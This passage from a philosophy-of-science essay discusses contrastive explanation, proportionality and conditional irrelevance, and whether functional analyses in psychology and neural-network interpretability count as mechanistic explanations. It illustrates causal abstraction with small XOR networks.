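Sober replies that giving someone more detail than they want is different from failing to explain. The cube's colour doesn't explain why it goes through only one hole, because the colour has no effect on the outcome. The particles can't be dismissed in the same way. A cube with different particles but the same dimensions would still go through only the square hole, just as a cube of a different colour would. But to show that the dimensions cause the outcome *instead of* the particles, one would also have to ask what would happen if the dimensions changed while every particle stayed as it was. That is impossible, so the comparison can't show that the particles are irrelevant.

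Sober also points out that Putnam's standard would rule out some good explanations. Suppose a gas leak starts a fire, which sets off an alarm. The alarm would have gone off whatever had started the fire. If an explanation is terrible whenever the outcome would have been the same without the cause it mentions, the leak is a terrible explanation of the alarm. But people often learn something by tracing an event's causes further back.

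As for generality, Sober thinks that science aims at depth as well as breadth and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. If one board and cube are made of oak and another pair of steel, the geometrical explanation treats both cases alike, while a particle-level explanation treats each separately. Some scientists prefer the unified account, and others find it more illuminating to learn that two different processes led to the same result. Sober calls this a matter of taste. Scientists normally count it in a theory's favour if it unifies different phenomena, but Sober replies that unification is a reason to *believe* a theory. In this example, we already accept both explanations as true and only have to choose which one to use.

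This reply is convincing against the claim that the particle calculation explains nothing. It is less convincing as an argument that the choice between the two explanations is a matter of taste, because people usually want an explanation to answer a definite question. Whether an explanation answers that question doesn't depend on their taste, even if their choice of question does.

### Why this rather than that?

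In a well-known story, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton's answer, though true, explains only why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used this story in his 1981 book *Forms of Explanation* to argue that why-questions are contrastive. "Why this?" is short for "why this rather than that?", and the "that" determines what counts as an answer. According to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, a blog post on the philosophy of science, Bas van Fraassen independently developed a similar account at about the same time. Before then, most philosophers had thought that to explain an outcome was to derive it from laws and initial conditions. On that older view, any correct particle-level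 derivation is an explanation, whereas on the contrastive view it can be correct in every detail and still not address the contrast someone asked about.

Garfinkel applied this to reduction with an example about foxes and rabbits. A rabbit dies in a region with many foxes. A lower-level explanation is that the rabbit crossed a clearing at a certain moment and came within reach of a particular hungry fox. This explains why that fox caught the rabbit then, rather than another fox catching it a week later. But if another fox would very probably have caught it anyway, the encounter does little to explain why the rabbit died rather than surviving the season. Nor does it explain why foxes are eating rabbits at a high rate, which is due to the large number of foxes.

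Suppose, for example, that each fox independently has a 5% chance of catching a given rabbit over a season. With 50 foxes, the chance that at least one catches the rabbit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With 49 foxes it still rounds to 92%, so removing any one fox makes almost no difference. With 10 foxes it falls to 40%. The rabbit's chance of being caught therefore depends heavily on how many foxes there are, but hardly at all on whether any particular fox is present.

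In another of Garfinkel's examples, a teacher decides before an exam that exactly one student will get an A. Mary gets it because she writes the best paper. That explains why Mary got the A rather than a classmate, but not why only one student got an A. Explaining every other student's grade in the same way wouldn't help, because all these explanations rely on the teacher's rule without explaining it.

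Critics of this argument can reply that a reductionist is free to change the question too. A reductionist could follow every rabbit rather than just one, and the complete record of encounters would entail how many died. The record alone wouldn't reveal what that number depended on, but the reductionist could use the same lower-level theory to work out what would happen to the same rabbits with a fifth as many foxes. Comparing the two results would explain why the death rate is high rather than low.

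An opponent might object that this answer relies on the number of foxes, which isn't part of any theory about how one fox catches one rabbit. Putnam raised a similar objection about economics in 1973, arguing that the laws of capitalist society rest on conditions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. Lugg answers that the same is true of accepted reductions. Nobody can deduce the pressure of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules without some facts about the container. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's only approximately, and only if one adds that the central mass is much larger than the others and that all the masses are far apart. It seems, then, that a reductionist may also include the number of foxes in an explanation.

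A higher-level explanation can also answer the wrong question. The encounter in the clearing, not the number of foxes, explains why this rabbit died and the one in the next burrow did not. It also explains why the rabbit died on Tuesday morning rather than surviving until noon, provided that no other fox was nearby. Sober makes a similar point by extending his smoking example. The two carcinogens might tend to produce different types of lung tumour, which respond to different treatments. "The patient smoked" would then be a poor answer for a doctor who wants to know why the patient has one type rather than the other.

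### Red or scarlet?

Even when we know the contrast, we still have to decide how much detail an answer should contain. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a standard called proportionality, which requires a cause to include enough detail to account for its effect and no more. In his example, a trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. If the pigeon pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to explain this by the target being red than by its being scarlet.

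Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's exact definition, which relies on the fact that some properties are more specific versions of others, as scarlet is of red and red is of coloured. A property C is proportional to an effect E if and only if:

- for any less specific version of C, if the target had had that property without having C, E would not have occurred; and
- for any more specific version of C, if the target had had C without having that property, E would still have occurred.

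"Red" describes the target at the right level of detail to explain why the pigeon pecked. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at another shade of red, and "coloured" is too general, because it would not have pecked at another colour.

Woodward agrees that red gives the better explanation, but he still counts the scarlet colour as a cause. On the interventionist account of causation he defends, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is roughly an ideal experimental manipulation that changes X and affects Y only through X. Replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would have stopped the pecking, so "the scarlet colour caused the pecking" is true. It is less informative because interventionists think a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under different conditions, and the scarlet explanation leaves out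 what the pigeon would have done if the target had been maroon.

Whether a cause is proportional depends on the effect being explained. If the pigeon also pecked faster at scarlet than at maroon, the target's being red would still explain why it pecked at all, but explaining why it pecked so fast would require the specific shade.

### When lower-level details stop mattering

Woodward offers a more general condition, conditional irrelevance, to specify when an explanation can safely leave out the lower level. Let X stand for one or more higher-level variables, Y for lower-level variables, and E for whatever needs explaining. Y is irrelevant to E, conditional on X, if three things are true:

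1. Some interventions on each of the X variables would change E.
2. Some interventions on the Y variables would change E.
3. Once X is fixed at particular values, no intervention on Y that is compatible with those values would change E.

In the pigeon's case, X is whether the target is red, Y is its exact shade, and E is whether the pigeon pecks. Turning a red target into a non-red one stops the pecking, so X is relevant. Changing the shade from scarlet to cyan also stops it, so Y is relevant too. But if the experimenter varies the shade while keeping the target red, the pigeon always pecks, and if the experimenter keeps it non-red and varies the shade from cyan to green to grey, the pigeon never pecks. The exact shade is therefore irrelevant to whether the pigeon pecks, given whether the target is red.

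The definition also distinguishes the cube's particles from its colour. The particles matter to the outcome, because removing enough of them from the corners would leave a cylinder that fits the round hole. They stop mattering only once the cube's dimensions and rigidity are fixed. The colour never matters, so it fails condition 2. Putnam was right that the geometrical explanation can omit the particles, but they are not irrelevant in the way that the colour is, as Sober correctly argued.

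Woodward stresses that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realizability, because it requires that *every* difference among the realizers leave the effect unchanged. Smoking doesn't meet this condition if one of Sober's two carcinogens is more dangerous than the other. So the fact that a higher-level kind has many realizers doesn't by itself justify ignoring the differences among them.

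The same detail can also be irrelevant to one effect and relevant to another. Given that a network computes XOR, its weights make no further difference to its outputs on the four XOR inputs, but they affect its output at x = y = 0.5, where networks A and B disagree.

Perfect conditional irrelevance is probably rare outside invented examples. Woodward's closest example from physics is a gas. Once its temperature, pressure and volume are fixed, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves its large-scale behaviour the same, but a tiny proportion of arrangements would behave differently. The departures are larger in psychology. Woodward thinks it plausible that facts about the brain remain relevant to many psychological phenomena even after all the psychological variables are fixed, and that an explanation mixing the two levels would then be better than a purely psychological one. Robertson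 (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, likewise argues that the autonomy of higher-level facts comes in degrees. She thinks philosophers who overlook this either demand complete independence from physics or dismiss the autonomy as merely apparent.

### Too detailed or nearly vacuous

The most serious objection to proportionality is that it doesn't pick out the explanations that scientists actually prefer. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, directs it at an earlier formulation of Woodward's, from 2010, which required each alternative state of the cause to go with a different state of the effect. She compares two explanations of the pecking:

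- The target was scarlet rather than cyan.
- The target was red rather than not red.

The scarlet explanation and the red explanation both fit the requirement perfectly, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, and at red and not at anything else. The requirement therefore gives no reason to prefer the more abstract explanation. Similar pairs of explanations can be found for almost any event. If a car would have crashed on a bend at any speed above 30 mph, one can explain the crash by saying that the car was going at more than 30 mph rather than less, or that it was going at exactly 50 rather than exactly 20.

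The obvious repair is to require an explanation to cover every circumstance in which the effect would or would not have occurred. Red then beats scarlet, because "scarlet rather than cyan" leaves out what the pigeon does when it sees maroon or green. But suppose that the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had offered it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. Now a third explanation does better still:

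- The pigeon saw a red target or got food or a tickle or an electrical stimulus, rather than none of these.

This explanation covers more circumstances than the one that mentions only red, but it gives little idea of what happened. Franklin-Hall says that such explanations suffer from "explanatory hypoxia" because they are pitched at too high a level. The same problem arises beyond the pigeon case, since either a bat or a stick of dynamite can break a vase, and either whiskey or salmonella can make someone vomit. She attributes the problem to interventionists treating anything that can take at least two values as a variable.

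Conditional irrelevance doesn't solve this problem by itself. Let X be whether at least one item on the long list occurs, and let Y be which of them occur. X and Y are both relevant to the pecking, but once X is fixed, Y makes no further difference. The nearly vacuous explanation therefore meets all three conditions. Meeting them ensures that certain details can be left out without losing information about *whether* the pigeon pecks, but not that an explanation without those details is a good account of why it pecked on this occasion.

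Putnam's own standard, that more general explanations are better, does worse. Blanchard (2020) points out in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* that by this standard the long list is a better explanation than red, since it applies to more cases of pecking. The standard was meant to show that the particle calculation is too specific, but it favours an explanation that is too general.

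### The interventionist reply

Woodward now responds that when several explanations of the same effect are true, we should, other things being equal, prefer the one that more fully shows what the effect depends on. "Red rather than not red" is a better explanation than "scarlet rather than cyan" because the latter omits all the other colours.

To deal with the long list, he distinguishes different values of one variable from different variables. A target can't be scarlet and cyan all over at the same time, so scarlet and cyan are two values of a single variable, colour. But an experimenter can change the target's colour and separately decide whether to tickle the pigeon, so colour and tickling are two variables. They also affect the pigeon by different routes. A blindfold would stop it from pecking at red targets but not from pecking when tickled. Merging everything into a single variable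 with the values "at least one of these" and "none of these" loses this information. A model with separate variables for colour, food, tickling and stimulation shows more of what the pecking depends on.

Woodward's reply concerns what makes the pigeon peck in general, and Blanchard adds one about single events. Interventionists explain an event in order to identify changes that would have prevented or altered it. Anyone who knows that the pigeon pecked because the target was red can work out that a cyan target would have prevented the pecking, so the red explanation contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation and more. The long list lacks some of this information. Someone who knows only that at least one item on the list occurred can't tell whether changing the target's colour would have made any difference, because for all they know somebody was tickling the pigeon. Blanchard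 therefore thinks an explanation improves when it covers more *alternatives* to the actual circumstance, such as other colours, but not when it covers independent ways of producing the same effect.

This shows that interventionists don't have to rank the long list above red. Blanchard argues that the long list is worse because it misleadingly suggests that preventing a tickle or withholding food might have stopped the pecking. Nobody was tickling or feeding the pigeon, so neither change would have done anything. He treats a broken window the same way. Suppose Suzy threw a rock at 3.8 metres per second and any speed above 3 would have broken the glass. "She threw it at more than 3 metres per second" is a better explanation than one that gives the exact speed and contrasts it with, say, 2 metres per second. It is also better than "either she threw it at more than 3 metres per second or a bomb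 went off".

Blanchard limits this ranking to explanations of single events. He thinks a list of all the ways to make pigeons peck is a perfectly appropriate answer to why they peck in general, even though the same list can explain almost nothing about one peck.

These replies deal well with both of Franklin-Hall's counterexamples, but they don't show that abstract explanations are always better than detailed ones. A chart could list hundreds of shades and record whether the pigeon pecks at each one. It would have more detail than anyone needs to explain why the pigeon pecked rather than not, but it would leave nothing out, and readers could see that the pigeon pecks at all the reds and at no other colour. Woodward thinks red explains the pecking no worse than the chart does, and he sees no need to claim that it explains it better. Blanchard is inclined to think red is still the better explanation,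 but doesn't argue for it.

### How a lower-level account can answer the question

The difference between the chart and the bare statement that the target was scarlet also applies to Putnam's peg. A calculation that follows the particles of one cube shows that it goes through one hole and not the other. It doesn't show whether the outcome depended on the cube's size, its shape or the kind of wood. But a physicist could repeat the calculation for cylinders, smaller cubes and steel cubes. The results would show that the material makes no difference as long as the cube is rigid, and that a smaller cube goes through the round hole once its diagonal is less than 1 inch. The physicist would then have answered Putnam's question from the lower level, and learned that most of the lower-level detail was unnecessary. Woodward makes the same point about gases, arguing that insofar as anyone can derive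 a gas's large-scale behaviour from the physics of its molecules, the derivation will itself show which differences between molecules don't matter.

A lower-level account can even answer more questions than a higher-level one. Franklin-Hall compares someone who knows only that pressing a car's accelerator makes it speed up with someone who also knows how the engine connects the two. The second person can give the same answers as the first, and can also say what would happen if a part of the engine failed. (Whether an abstract answer, such as the one about the cube's dimensions, is itself a description of a mechanism is a further dispute.)

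Woodward responds by counting only explanations that somebody has produced. In the mid-1950s, the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, occurs. He had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, from which superconductivity presumably follows, but that did not give him an explanation. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for finding one. Likewise, no economist would accept "it follows from particle physics" as an explanation of a fall in share prices, even if it does follow.

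A reductionist can answer that this only shows what people are able to calculate. Woodward agrees that human limitations are part of the reason for using higher-level explanations. But they can't be the whole reason, because needing a simpler explanation doesn't guarantee that one exists. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff have described a simple computer model that produces realistic fluid flow although it leaves out most of what the fluid's constituents do. They remark that if large-scale behaviour depended sensitively on small-scale detail, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks. In fact a bulldozer does much the same thing whatever its individual quarks are doing, and this would be true even if people could calculate what every quark did.

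Putnam's example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. A true account of the particles in one cube, or of one fox's encounter with one rabbit, can fail to answer the question asked, and adding more detail about the same event won't help. The answer requires a comparison with cases in which the outcome would have been different. Lower-level theories can often supply that comparison, so the argument gives no reason to think the answer must always come from a higher level.

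## Is an abstract, functional explanation still a mechanistic one?

The dimensions of Putnam's cube explain why it goes through one hole and not the other, without any mention of particles. Some philosophers would call this a mechanistic explanation that leaves out unnecessary detail, while others would say it isn't mechanistic at all. They disagree in the same way about psychology, where researchers often explain what people can do without saying which parts of the brain do it.

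### Functional analyses as sketches

In the 1960s, the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a short list of digits and, after a pause, asked whether a particular digit had been on it. People took as long to answer "yes" as to answer "no". If they stopped searching at the first match, "no" answers would take longer, because with a list of six they would check all six digits before answering "no" but only 3.5 on average before answering "yes". Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after finding a match.

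*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) uses this experiment as an example of functional analysis, which explains a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones. Here the simpler capacities include encoding the digits, comparing them and choosing a response. The analysis doesn't refer to neurons or brain regions. Robert Cummins, who developed the idea in 1983, thought that such an analysis often doesn't constrain how the system divides into parts.

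Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue instead that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism. It leaves out some of the mechanism's structure and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in the missing parts. In a blog post about a draft of the article, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concluded that psychological explanation isn't autonomous from neuroscience, because both describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

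This doesn't make psychology dispensable. Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms, so comparing two digits can be a single step in one mechanism and also have a mechanism of its own. Mechanists also don't have to ask for every detail. Craver distinguishes a sketch, which has gaps or filler words such as "process" and "regulate", from an ideally complete model. Weiskopf (2011) explains in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that a complete model in this sense omits nothing *relevant*. An account of how neurons release neurotransmitter can leave out many of the structures inside the cell without being any worse.

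Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that a mechanistic explanation can even leave out what any of its parts are made of. Their example was a set of small wiring patterns that recur in the chemistry of cells. In one such pattern, molecule X switches on molecule Y, and molecule Z needs both X and Y to switch on. Because Y takes time to build up, a brief burst of X ends before Z can start, so only a long signal switches Z on. This explanation works for any three molecules with these connections and suitable timing. It is mechanistic because it describes parts and their organization, but it covers cells with quite different chemistry.

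*The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (Kaplan and Craver, 2011) proposes a more exact test, on which a model explains a phenomenon only if two conditions hold. Its variables must plausibly correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or organization, and the dependencies between variables must plausibly correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

One of the models they examine describes people wagging both index fingers. At low speeds, people can move their fingers either in mirror image or in parallel (both to the left, then both to the right). As they speed up, parallel movement breaks down and they switch to mirror image. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model captures this in an equation for φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

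dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Mirror-image movement (φ = 0) is stable for any positive a and b. Parallel movement (φ = π) is stable only while b/a is greater than ¼, and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The equation therefore predicts the switch, but a and b don't stand for any muscle, nerve or brain region. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the model describes the switch without explaining it. That seems a little harsh, since we can use the equation to work out what would happen at a different speed, which interventionists like Woodward regard as part of explaining. But it doesn't help us work out what would happen if a particular nerve were damaged.

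### Models whose elements match no parts

Weiskopf argues that many good psychological models would also fail Kaplan and Craver's test. One of his examples, ALCOVE, models how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered examples and picks the category whose members are most similar. "Attentional gates" adjust how much each feature counts, so colour might matter a lot in one task and shape in another. Another model, JIM, recognises objects by breaking them down into simple solids such as blocks, cylinders and cones.

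These models describe causal processes with distinct components, but Weiskopf thinks the components needn't correspond to parts of the brain. A model may treat many scattered properties as one thing. For example, a model of how people understand sentences has a limited quantity called "activation", which stands for neurotransmitter function, metabolic support and the state of the connections in a region. A model may also divide a process into stages that have no separate locations in the brain. JIM detects corners and axes of symmetry in separate networks, but the visual cortex may not have a separate map for each. An attentional gate may not have a specific location in the brain either.

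Some components are outright fictions. JIM needs distant cells to fire in synchrony, so its designers connected them with "fast enabling links" that carry signals at infinite speed, which they knew was impossible.

A mechanist can reply that such models are just immature sketches. Weiskopf accepts that some may turn out to be, but denies that all of them must. When psychologists refine a model like ALCOVE, they usually add functional detail, which doesn't bring it closer to a list of neural parts. He also denies that the models merely describe behaviour. Researchers can run them on new data, change their settings or damage them artificially, and compare the results with what people do. Attentional gates even meet Craver's criteria for real parts. They have stable properties, show up in several independent kinds of experiment, respond to manipulation and belong to normal functioning.

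This last point may help the mechanists more than it helps Weiskopf. If attentional gates meet the criteria for real parts, a mechanist can accept them as parts. Weiskopf objects that if a part can be spread over much of the cortex, it becomes hard to say where one mechanism stops and another starts, and the word "mechanism" loses most of its content. The infinitely fast links are a clearer problem for the sketch view, because adding detail can't turn an impossible component into a real one. But the links themselves seem to explain nothing, since JIM requires only that distant cells fire together. There is evidence that distant brain regions do synchronize.

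Rumana objects on different grounds, arguing that a functional analysis may already be complete. Suppose we ask why people in Sternberg's experiment didn't take longer to answer when the digit was missing. "They check the whole list either way" answers this contrastive question, and information about neurons wouldn't improve the answer. (Psychologists later showed that comparing all the digits at once could produce the same response times, so the answer may be false, but that wouldn't make it incomplete.) Rumana thinks the sketch argument is plausible only for explanations of everything about a single event, such as one person's response on one occasion.

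This is a good reason to stop calling every functional analysis a sketch, but we can still call these analyses mechanistic, because checking digits one after another is an activity organized in time inside the person who does it.

### Efficient codes and minimal models

Other explanations in neuroscience are harder to count as mechanistic. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, discusses computations that turn up again and again in different nervous systems. One of them, called normalization, divides each neuron's input by the total input to a group of neurons. In a simple form, the response R of a neuron with input D is:

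R = D / (σ + total input)

Here σ is a constant. If σ is 10, D is 10 and the total is 40, then R is 0.2. If every input becomes four times as strong, R rises only to 40/170, or about 0.24. The response therefore depends mostly on the neuron's share of the total. Neuroscientists have found normalization in the retina, in the visual cortex and in the part of a fly's brain that processes smells, and the biophysical mechanisms behind it vary.

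Chirimuuta argues that examining any one of these mechanisms does little to explain why normalization is so common. A better explanation is that a neuron can respond only within a limited range, and normalization is an efficient way to transmit information within that range. She compares such efficient-coding explanations to explanations in evolutionary biology that appeal to what is optimal.

If Chirimuuta's example is a good explanation, then Kaplan and Craver's requirement is too strong. A mechanist can fairly reply that efficiency explains why neurons compute this function rather than how they do it, but the requirement covers explanations in neuroscience generally, including those that answer "why" questions.

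Ross (2014) raises a related difficulty in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*. Neurons with different ion channels can start firing in the same way, slowly at first and then faster as the input current grows. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of all these neurons reduce to the same simple equation near the point where firing starts. Ross argues that this reduction explains why such different neurons behave alike, and that Kaplan and Craver's framework cannot accommodate this kind of explanation.

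Her argument draws on Robert Batterman's account of "minimal models", which he and Collin Rice developed further in 2014. Their main example from physics is a kind of computer model of fluid flow described by Goldenfeld and Kadanoff. In it, imaginary particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to a few rules. Water molecules don't move this way, yet the simulated fluid flows through a pipe as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls.

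Batterman and Rice think that listing a few important features the model and the water share, such as the conservation of momentum, isn't enough of an explanation, because it leaves open why all their other differences don't matter. Physicists can answer that question with mathematical techniques that remove small-scale detail step by step and show that a large class of systems ends up with the same large-scale behaviour. For Batterman and Rice, this demonstration is the explanation, not any resemblance between the model and the water.

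Marc Lange made two convincing objections in 2015. First, if the model explains how water flows because both belong to the same class, then water should explain how the model flows equally well, but no one explains the model that way. Second, belonging to that class is a feature the model and the water share, so the account may turn into the view it was meant to replace.

Lange's objections concern what the model contributes. They don't undermine the mathematical demonstration, which still explains why systems with different small-scale workings behave alike. The demonstration usually begins with descriptions of mechanisms, but describing any one mechanism wouldn't explain this similarity, because it is a fact about many mechanisms.

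### How far can "mechanism" stretch?

The dispute would be merely verbal if mechanists could absorb any counterexample by widening the word "mechanism". They have widened it. Levy and Bechtel (2016), in *Towards Mechanism 2.0*, want to move away from machine-like examples with fixed parts in fixed positions. In a nerve impulse, for instance, the structure of individual ions matters less than their relative concentrations on the two sides of the membrane. In the daily clock of certain bacteria, one of three proteins changes partners during the cycle, so even the organization changes.

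Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the nerve impulse in 1952, when little was known about the molecules involved. Craver treats their equation for the membrane's conductance as a description that explains nothing, but Levy and Bechtel use the same work to illustrate how much scientists can learn about a mechanism from concentrations alone.

But Levy and Bechtel still require a mechanistic explanation to describe parts and operations, and they exclude explanations by purpose and perhaps mathematical ones. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, likewise argue that mechanistic explanation is only one type of explanation, since it doesn't apply in pure mathematics, for example.

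So the dispute about models like ALCOVE is mostly verbal. Both sides can agree that the model describes a causal process inside a person, that experiments can test it, and that its components may have no precise location. Whether they call it mechanistic then depends on how strictly they use the word "part". The dispute about efficient coding is not verbal, because the efficiency of a code isn't a part of a neuron or something that a part does, even if "part" is used loosely. Definitions also can't settle whether the steps in a functional model match anything that happens inside the system. That is an empirical question, and researchers can investigate it much more directly in artificial networks than in brains, because they can record and change every activation.

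### Parts and activities in a neural network

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour into simpler functions, find the components that carry them out, and work out how these components act together. One of their examples is CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP tended to classify the apple as a phone. Researchers found units in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. This explanation describes components and what they do, but not the model's weights.

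Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanists' vocabulary in more detail. A network's units, layers and circuits are its entities, and the operations on them, such as activation and pooling (merging the outputs of several units), are its activities. One mechanism can be part of another, as in biology, so detecting edges can be a step in recognising a face. Rabiza assumes that units count as entities because they are mathematical abstractions of what are ultimately hardware components. This is a weak basis, because a chip normally uses the same circuitry to compute many different units in turn. It seems better to say that a network's parts are functional, and that they count as real because changing them has stable effects. But this uses "part" in the wide sense that Weiskopf thought would empty the word "mechanism" of content.

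Researchers can also divide a network into parts in more than one way. A common tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into features, and the number it finds depends on the settings researchers choose. One feature at a coarse setting can split into several narrower ones at a finer setting. Interpretability researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true decomposition, and suggest judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

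Still, not every description of a system explains it mechanistically. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that calling a language model's activity "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" only redescribes it. They also note that finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the internal state that seems to carry it and see whether the output changes accordingly.

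### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this test precise. It relates a detailed low-level model L, such as a network's own equations, to a simpler high-level model H, such as an algorithm. A map, usually written τ, translates states of L into states of H. Several states of L may translate into the same state of H, and τ can ignore some of L's variables.

The map must also respect interventions. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave an influential set of definitions in 2019, whose central condition is roughly:

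τ(the result of intervention i on L) = the result of the corresponding intervention on H

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm. Beckers and Halpern require τ itself to determine which interventions correspond. If researchers could choose the correspondence separately, they could match models that have little to do with each other. In the form most often used for neural networks, each high-level variable also has its own group of low-level variables.

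Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2021, using interchange interventions. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers suspect that one group of units stores the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations of that group. Then they run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones. If they are right, the network should give (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the sum can be detected in those units but later layers don't use it, the answer will stay at 6. Unlike an ablation that sets units to zero, this experiment inserts a state that the network produces on some input.

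Geiger and colleagues trained language models to judge logical relations between sentences, then tested whether the models' internal workings matched a step-by-step logical procedure. A model based on BERT, a network from 2018, matched parts of the procedure, but a simpler network showed no such structure. A match like this is evidence that a functional description fits a network's internal causes, but it doesn't rule out other descriptions. If τ, the mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, can be arbitrarily complex, far too many algorithms fit.

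### The XOR networks at several levels

Networks A and B are small enough to check by hand. Each gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, but their hidden units respond differently:

| Input (x, y) | Number of ones | A's hidden state (h1, h2) | B's hidden state (h1, h2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

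One high-level model counts the ones in the input, then outputs 1 if the count is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A realizes this model. Its three hidden states correspond to the counts 0, 1 and 2, and changing the hidden state affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding count. For example, if we run A on (1, 1) but insert the hidden state from (0, 1), its output changes from 0 to 1, just as the high-level model's output does when we change the count from 2 to 1.

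Network B doesn't realize the counting model, because its hidden state is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no map can translate one state into both 0 and 2. This problem appears only when we try to translate B's hidden states into counts. Swapping whole hidden states and checking only the outputs would not reveal it. In these networks the output depends on the inputs only through the hidden layer, so inserting the whole hidden state from another input always produces the output for that input. Since the counts 0 and 2 both lead to an output of 0, B would pass every such test.

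B realizes a different model, which registers whether x alone is 1, y alone is 1, or the inputs are equal. A doesn't realize that model, because its hidden state is the same for inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). But both networks realize a coarser model whose only intermediate step registers whether the inputs differ. For A, the hidden state (1, 0) translates into "yes" and the other two into "no". For B, the hidden states (0, 1) and (1, 0) translate into "yes" and (0, 0) into "no".

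Network C, which is network A with doubled hidden activations, also fits this scheme. Its hidden states (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 2) translate into the counts 0, 1 and 2.

| High-level model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many inputs are 1? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which input, if either, is 1 on its own? | No | Yes | No |
| Do the inputs differ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. A and C have different activations but count in the same way. A and B have different mechanisms when described in terms of counting, but the same mechanism when described in terms of whether the inputs differ.

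Whether a description passes can also depend on how we read the output. Suppose we describe network A as computing "at least one, but not both", with h1 showing whether at least one input is 1 and h2 showing whether both are. This fits all four inputs. Suppose we then run A on (1, 1) but change h1 from 2 to 1, the value it has on (0, 1). At least one input is 1 in both cases, so according to the description the output should still be 0. The actual output is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. The description therefore fails if the exact output matters, but it passes this test and every similar one if we round each output to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

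Coarser descriptions fit more networks but reveal less about how each one works. In the model that registers whether the inputs differ, the intermediate step already has the same value as the output, so any network that computes XOR through a hidden layer fits this model, whatever the hidden layer does. The model satisfies the formal definition of an abstraction, but as a mechanistic explanation it adds almost nothing to the statement that the network computes XOR.

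The finer model also predicts outputs better on other inputs. At x = y = 0.5, A gives 1 and B gives 0. The inputs add up to 1, so someone who knows that A works from the sum can predict its output. Someone who knows only that A registers whether the inputs differ would expect 0.

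## Do networks trained on the same task end up with the same mechanism?

Whether networks A and B share a mechanism depends on the level of description, so anyone comparing two trained networks has to decide how much detail to consider. Philosophers faced the same problem when comparing brains, and some concluded that many supposed cases of multiple realization come from using inconsistent levels of detail.

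### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) object that Putnam's comparison of humans with octopuses describes mental states coarsely and brains finely. Hunger is the same in both animals only if it means something as general as a tendency to look for food. Humans and octopuses look for different foods in different ways, so a finer description would separate their hunger too. But Putnam counts their brains as different if there is any visible difference between them. Bechtel and Mundale would expect mental states and brain states to match one to one if researchers described both at the same level of detail.

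They add that neuroscientists often describe brains coarsely. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the cortex, which researchers still use, drew on 55 species, and he gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Neuroscientists also study macaques to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if every species saw in its own way. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Shapiro, who is also sceptical of multiple realization, objected that this evidence compares only brain structures inherited from a common ancestor. A better test would look for different brains that produce similar vision.

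Two training runs that start from different random weights almost never end with the same weights. If two networks that get every answer right count as working differently just because their weights differ, then multiple realization is everywhere and means very little. Networks that share a design are like related species, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a universal mechanism than agreement between networks of different designs.

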